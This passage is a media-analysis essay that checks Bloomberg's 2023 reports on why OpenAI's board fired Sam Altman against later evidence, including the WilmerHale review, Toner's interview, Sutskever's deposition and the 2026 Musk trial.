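Better clues to the board's thinking were available by then. The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* reported that the board had defended the firing in a memo to staff on Sunday night. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cited The Information's report that Sutskever had told staff Altman's behavior had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. Sutskever's explanation repeated the neglected half of the board's sentence in plainer language.

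After she left the board, Toner also rejected part of the first explanation. "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work," she wrote on X, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bret Taylor later said, in a statement quoted by Windows Central, that the WilmerHale review had ruled out product safety and the pace of development as reasons.

### The December account

When Bloomberg returned to the question on 8 December, its central claims came from different sources, described as "multiple people familiar with the board's thinking". That description suggests directors or people they confided in. The sources said the firing was the culmination of months spent considering Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and a perceived lack of transparency. Bloomberg explained that directors who could not get a clear picture from Altman could not supervise him.

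The December account described Sutskever's reduced role and his appeal to the board in almost the same words as the first-night report. But Bloomberg no longer wrote that Altman and the directors had clashed over the speed of development or over commercial products, and it did not mention the chip venture. It also did not tell readers that its explanation had changed.

One person said directors had begun talking about removing Altman earlier in the autumn. One person familiar with the directors' thinking said some senior executives had complained to the board about Altman, but warily, because they feared what might happen if he found out. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return. This was true, but it is weak evidence against the complaints, because executives who feared Altman would also have had a reason to support him in public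 once his return looked likely.

#### Toner's paper

Bloomberg gave the most detail about a research paper Toner had co-written for her Georgetown center in October. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot. In a passage the New York Times quoted, Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". On Foundering, Huet later described the paper's comments on the two companies as brief and fairly mild, while Ghaffary said parts of the paper could be read as presenting Anthropic as the better example.

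Altman told Toner that the paper could cause problems. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI, and according to Bloomberg's source, Altman worried that it would take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper trouble. Toner then emailed the other directors to tell them about the paper and offer to answer questions. In the New York Times version, she offered to write the board an apology, and Altman accepted. The two versions could describe the same email.

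The directors objected more to what Altman did next. He tried to have Toner removed, and multiple people told Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to one another, suggesting that the others agreed she should resign. One of these people said Altman told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." Bloomberg wrote that McCauley "resisted" that characterization. The New York Times reported the next day that when directors asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner removed, she said this was "absolutely false".

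OpenAI told both outlets that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but did not give Altman's version. The conversations were private, so without a recording or a message written at the time, the dispute depends on the participants' memories. Still, the remark is the most specific example of alleged dishonesty by Altman in Bloomberg's coverage that year, and directors could check it by asking McCauley.

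#### The apology

Bloomberg also reported that during the talks on his return, Altman had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for a director's removal. One person said the directors were worried that an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for the firing, when they believed the problems went deeper.

The offer to apologize changes the account of the November talks, when Bloomberg's sources had said it was Altman who wanted a statement clearing him. It also seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply, because Altman was ready to apologize for misrepresenting people in conversations he remembered so differently. Bloomberg's article doesn't show whether he accepted part of the complaint or was willing to say whatever would get him his job back.

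### What other outlets had already published

Bloomberg acknowledged that much of its December account was not new. The New York Times had reported the dispute over the paper by 22 November. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* noted that the Times had obtained an email in which Altman described reprimanding Toner. Futurism summarized the Times's report of Altman's concern about the regulator. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called the Times story the first he had seen to offer "a glimmer of an explanation". The Times story also described more than a year of fighting inside the board, including over who should fill its empty seats.

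The New Yorker then reported that Altman had set directors against each other to force Toner out, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. On the same Friday as Bloomberg's December account, the Washington Post reported that "a small number of senior leaders" at OpenAI had accused Altman of being psychologically abusive and of pitting employees against each other, as quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*.

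Bloomberg credited the Post for some details of the employee unrest, and the New Yorker and the Times for some details of Altman's conversations with directors. It credited nobody for the offer of an apology or the directors' reason for refusing it, so it seems to have reported those itself.

The outlets agreed, but they may have shared sources. The Post cited two people "familiar with the board's thinking", the same phrase that Bloomberg used, and a director's friend or adviser could easily have spoken to both that week. The Times interviewed more than 25 people, so it depended least on any one group. It kept the older explanation that the firing resulted from years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige, but it also reported that the directors thought Altman was dishonest.

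### Foundering, June 2024

Huet went further than the December account in the last episode of her series on OpenAI. She said that the dispute over Toner's paper was part of a pattern and that the directors had lost trust in Altman over time. The episode quotes an interview in which Toner accused him of lying. Huet also linked the loss of trust to the board's mission, saying the directors had begun to see Altman as a threat to making sure that AI benefited humanity. In this version, the directors needed an honest chief executive because of safety, even if no particular safety decision led them to fire him.

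In the episode, a Bloomberg reporter retold an earlier claim more firmly. In December, Bloomberg wrote that McCauley had resisted the remark about Toner. In June, Huet said that Altman had attributed the remark to an unnamed director "when in fact that board member was on Helen's side". Huet again relied on a source, and OpenAI again replied that Altman remembered the conversations differently. Ghaffary contributed to the episode and had assisted on the December account, so the episode should not count as separate confirmation.

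Huet also gave her own opinion of Altman, which news reports normally omit. "Sam is slippery," she said, and listeners could not be sure that he meant what he said. Her main example was that Altman had repeatedly said the board should be able to fire him, but criticized the board when it did. She also cited his promises of transparency and Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers after the actress had refused to provide her voice. These examples may support a judgment about Altman's character, but they don't show what he told the directors. Huet acknowledged that the public might never know exactly what the board meant.

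Huet also gave time to the other side. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, blamed the board and said that three of the four members who fired Altman had no real experience on other boards. When Huet pointed out that some of them had served on boards, Hoffman said he meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

### Altman's own account, January 2025

Altman discussed the firing at greater length in an interview with Josh Tyrangiel for Bloomberg Businessweek. According to Futurism, he said he had had issues with "various board members" over what he saw as conflicts or other problematic behavior, and that they were unhappy with "the way that I tried to get them off the board". He added, "Lesson learned on that."

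This is the most useful thing Altman told Bloomberg for judging the December account. He confirmed under his own name that he had tried to remove directors and that his methods had angered them. He also spoke of more than one director, while Bloomberg had reported only the attempt against Toner. But he did not admit to misrepresenting anyone's views, and he accused the board of deception in turn. He said he was angriest when the board appointed Shear after asking him to come back, which he told Tyrangiel was "real deception," as Quartz reported.

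Altman's tone was milder in *Reflections*, an essay he published around the same time and said Tyrangiel had partly prompted. He called the firing "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" and wrote that nobody on his side had been able to get satisfactory answers about why it happened. This is hard to reconcile with his offer, during the five days between his firing and return, to apologize for how he had treated the directors, unless he thought that complaint was too small to explain the firing.

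On a Bloomberg podcast about the interview, Tyrangiel described the firing as "a conflict around the purpose of the work" (Bloomberg, 2025). He thought the directors were purists who would rather let OpenAI die than see it give up its nonprofit standards, and that Altman would not let that happen. He did not adopt the explanation his Bloomberg colleagues had reached, and his view is close to the one in the Big Take feature from fourteen months earlier.

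He called it his own theory and a hunch, and he cited no source on the board. OpenAI had invited him to do the interview, and he said it had things it wanted to "straighten out for the record". A remark by Toner gives his theory some support. The New York Times reported that when Kwon told the directors they could not have a duty to let the company die, she answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". But she said this a few hours after the firing, in an argument about whether to reverse it, so it is better evidence of what the directors were prepared to risk than of why they fired Altman.

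## How well do Bloomberg's reports match later testimony?

Later evidence supports most of Bloomberg's December account but undercuts much of the explanation Bloomberg gave on the night of the firing. The evidence emerged over more than two years and under very different conditions. A law firm questioned witnesses in private, one director gave a podcast interview, and from 2025 the main participants answered lawyers' questions under oath.

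### The WilmerHale review, March 2024

OpenAI hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, the day Bloomberg published its December account. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It reported to a committee of Taylor and Summers, and the public saw only the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024.

According to the summary, the firing resulted from a "loss of trust" between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. This means the directors sincerely thought Altman had not been candid with them, but not necessarily that they were right. The firm found that they had acted within their discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct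 "did not mandate removal".

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) opened by reporting that the review had cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Conduct can justify firing someone without requiring it, so this wording leaves open whether the board had good reason to fire him. The headline omitted that distinction.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they were not neutral about whether he should stay. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay on an internet forum, points out that any board would write such a summary to suit its own aims, and that companies rarely publish the full reports of internal investigations.

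### Toner's interview, May 2024

Toner gave her first long interview since the review in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show. She was not under oath and was defending a decision that had failed, but she gave examples that people at OpenAI could contradict. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures.

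She also said that in October 2023 two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent supporting screenshots. She said they had "since tried to kind of minimize" these complaints. She thought her own research paper was "way overplayed in the press", and said the directors cared instead that Altman had lied to some of them afterward to get her off the board. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that she also disputed speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board.

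Altman replied that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. The forum essay examined each of her claims. It accepted the one about ChatGPT but questioned whether it showed misconduct, since the underlying model had been available for months and nobody had expected the chatbot to be so popular. On the alleged lies to directors, it noted that Toner was the only named source, and that the anonymous accounts in several newspapers and magazines could all have come from her and McCauley. The "multiple people" in Bloomberg's December account could also have been Toner and McCauley.

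### Sutskever's deposition, October 2025

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable purpose. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces the public portions of his testimony.

Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, beginning with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him for it. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He believed the right response was to fire Altman.

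Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through the memo, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked Murati's accounts with the people they described, including Lightcap and Kwon. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also said the process that led to the firing was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

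Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests gave him little reason to damage its chief executive, which makes his testimony about his own views more credible, though it doesn't make Murati's screenshots more reliable.

Eddy also asked him about a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article that relied on anonymous sources. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board under which Altman could be replaced, but rejected the article's claim that he had expected employees to cheer. He said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

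### The trial, April–May 2026

The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, before a nine-person jury. Jurors watched recorded testimony by Murati, Toner and McCauley, which let the lawyers choose which parts to play. Sutskever and Nadella testified in person on 11 May, and Altman the next day.

In testimony the court heard on 6 May, Murati described Altman as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had pitted executives against one another and undermined her. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain the firing more fully.

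Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", Newsday reported. The directors had seen a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. McCauley listed much the same concerns and added the complaints of senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Altman denied this under oath, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and referring to "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". His denial concerns his intentions and doesn't rule out that he unintentionally gave directors a false impression.

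#### How Bloomberg covered the testimony

Rachel Metz, who wrote Bloomberg's first story on the firing in 2023, reported on Altman's testimony with Madlin Mekelburg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026). The surviving version of their story, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), dates from that afternoon. It includes the first question from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, "Are you completely trustworthy?", and Altman's answer, "I believe so," but does not include Altman's denial that he had tried to deceive the board.

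Bloomberg's story was more precise about Sutskever than some competing reports. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg wrote only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. Bloomberg's wording is closer to the deposition, in which he said he had considered Altman's removal for "at least a year" but rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible.

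The same story is almost certainly mistaken in reporting that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's top executives. Reuters and Business Insider both reported that she was describing Altman. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes the Business Insider report, in which Murati said her issue was not safety, "it is about Sam creating chaos". Bloomberg had updated this version of its story once, but it carries no correction.

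#### The verdict

In closing arguments, Molo told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they didn't trust Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Eddy answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

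The verdict in Musk's case against Altman doesn't settle which witnesses were right about the firing, because jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the 2023 board. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) made clear that they had not reached the central claim. The opening of Bloomberg Tax's *Elon Musk Loses Case Against Sam Altman Over OpenAI's Overhaul* (2026), published a day earlier, could mislead a hurried reader because it reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims of betrayal before giving the missed deadline as the reason.

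### Claim by claim

"Confirmed" in this table means that a named participant later supported the claim and no other participant is known to have contradicted it. Dates in the second column are from 2023.

| Bloomberg's claim | Date and sourcing | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firing followed clashes over the safety and speed of AI development | 17 November; one person with direct knowledge | OpenAI's summary of the review rules out both as causes; Toner and McCauley cite honesty and oversight | Revised |
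| Directors began discussing Altman's removal earlier in the autumn | 8 December; one person | Toner says serious talks were under way by late October | Confirmed |
| Sutskever took his concerns to the board and won over Toner, among others | 17 November; no source given | Toner calls his approach a starting point | Confirmed |
| Senior executives complained to the board about Altman | 8 December; one person familiar with directors' thinking | Toner describes two executives; Murati's screenshots reached the board | Confirmed |
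| Altman misquoted McCauley to get Toner removed | 8 December; one person for the exact words | Toner says he lied to directors; Altman denies trying to deceive them | Disputed |
| Altman's outside fundraising contributed to the firing | 17 November, one person; 19 November, no attribution | Toner and McCauley emphasize other reasons | Untested |
| The firing surprised Nadella | 17 November, one person; 18 November, several | Nadella testifies that he had no warning | Confirmed |
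| Nadella led the talks on Altman's return | 19 November; some of the people familiar | Nadella denies demanding Altman's reinstatement | Disputed |

#### Safety and candor

The first claim has some support, because some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. According to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from review by its deployment safety board, an internal body. Sutskever's memo included a similar episode involving the model GPT-4 Turbo, but he said in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

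A director who believed this story could have objected to the missing safety review, to the lie about it, or to both. Murati said her complaint was not about safety. McCauley came closer to linking safety and honesty, testifying that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Bloomberg's source on the first night may therefore have described real arguments but misjudged their role in the decision.

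#### When it began, and who approached whom

Later evidence puts the start of the trouble long before the chatbot announcement that the Big Take feature emphasized, though the date depends on what counts as the beginning. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He waited until several directors had left the board and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The directors' discussions came later, and the December account dated them correctly.

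Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal by the autumn of 2022, which also weakens the first-night report's suggestion that he turned against Altman because OpenAI had reduced his role in October 2023. The reduced role may have added to his anger. The directors already had their own concerns about Altman. Toner said they had been struggling for years to get reliable information from him, and they asked Sutskever for supporting evidence.

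#### The remark about McCauley

Sutskever's deposition complicates Bloomberg's most specific allegation. He testified that he thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, that he had discussed her removal with Altman, and that he had supported it "at least at one point." If Altman told other directors that a colleague wanted Toner to leave, that would have been true of Sutskever at some point.

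Bloomberg's sources, however, accused Altman of saying that McCauley wanted Toner out. Toner's interview supports the general charge that he misled directors about her, but she didn't repeat the alleged quotation. Altman's general denial under oath doesn't address the exact words either. An honest mix-up is somewhat more plausible because another director did want Toner out, but it wouldn't explain why several directors thought they had caught him in a pattern of deception.

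#### Money and Microsoft

No later evidence connects the Tigris chip venture to the vote. Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund shows that at least one director worried about what Altman disclosed of his outside interests, but the fund was separate from Tigris. At the trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Those questions concerned his trustworthiness, not the board's reasons for firing him. The WilmerHale summary rules out OpenAI's finances as a cause and does not mention Altman's own ventures.

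Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He described OpenAI's handling of the firing as "amateur city", which suggests contempt more than the fury that Bloomberg reported on the first night. He also told the jury that he could not get clear answers from the directors, as he had said in interviews in 2023.

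Nadella's part in Altman's return is harder to judge. Wang reported that Nadella described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilize OpenAI, while one of Musk's lawyers called him instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Jurors also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors. Nadella had reason to play down Microsoft's influence, and the lawyer had reason to play it up, because Musk was suing Microsoft, which he accused of helping OpenAI betray its mission.

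### What the December account left out

In November, Bloomberg accurately presented Murati as one of the people trying to bring Altman back, but did not mention that she had also supplied much of the evidence against him. Its December report that senior executives had complained about Altman did not name her either. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had taken her concerns to the board.

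Naming Murati would have weakened OpenAI's reply that its senior leaders had all asked for Altman's return, because she had both complained about him and supported his return. She testified that by then OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", so she could want him back and still stand by what she had said about him.

The case against Altman also rests on fewer independent sources than the number of witnesses suggests. Sutskever's memo drew mostly on material from Murati, and the directors used the memo, so their agreement about how Altman treated executives rests partly on her account. Toner and McCauley could speak independently about what Altman had told the board.

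The December account also omitted the discussions about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The Information first reported these on 20 November 2023, writing that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sutskever confirmed under oath that there had been a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but he did not know which side made first contact. He said the directors and Anthropic's leaders had a call on the weekend after the firing. He described the talks as "extremely" brief and said they ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

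Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. This is only his recollection, and OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, had an interest in eliciting it. She had already asked him about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic and about the paper in which Toner praised the company.

On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that the directors had approached at least two prominent technology executives about running OpenAI, and Amodei could have been one of them. But its coverage that weekend presented the board as choosing between Altman and another chief executive. The directors were also considering giving control of the company to its rival Anthropic, which would have mattered a great deal to the investors and employees whose campaign to reinstate Altman Bloomberg was following closely.
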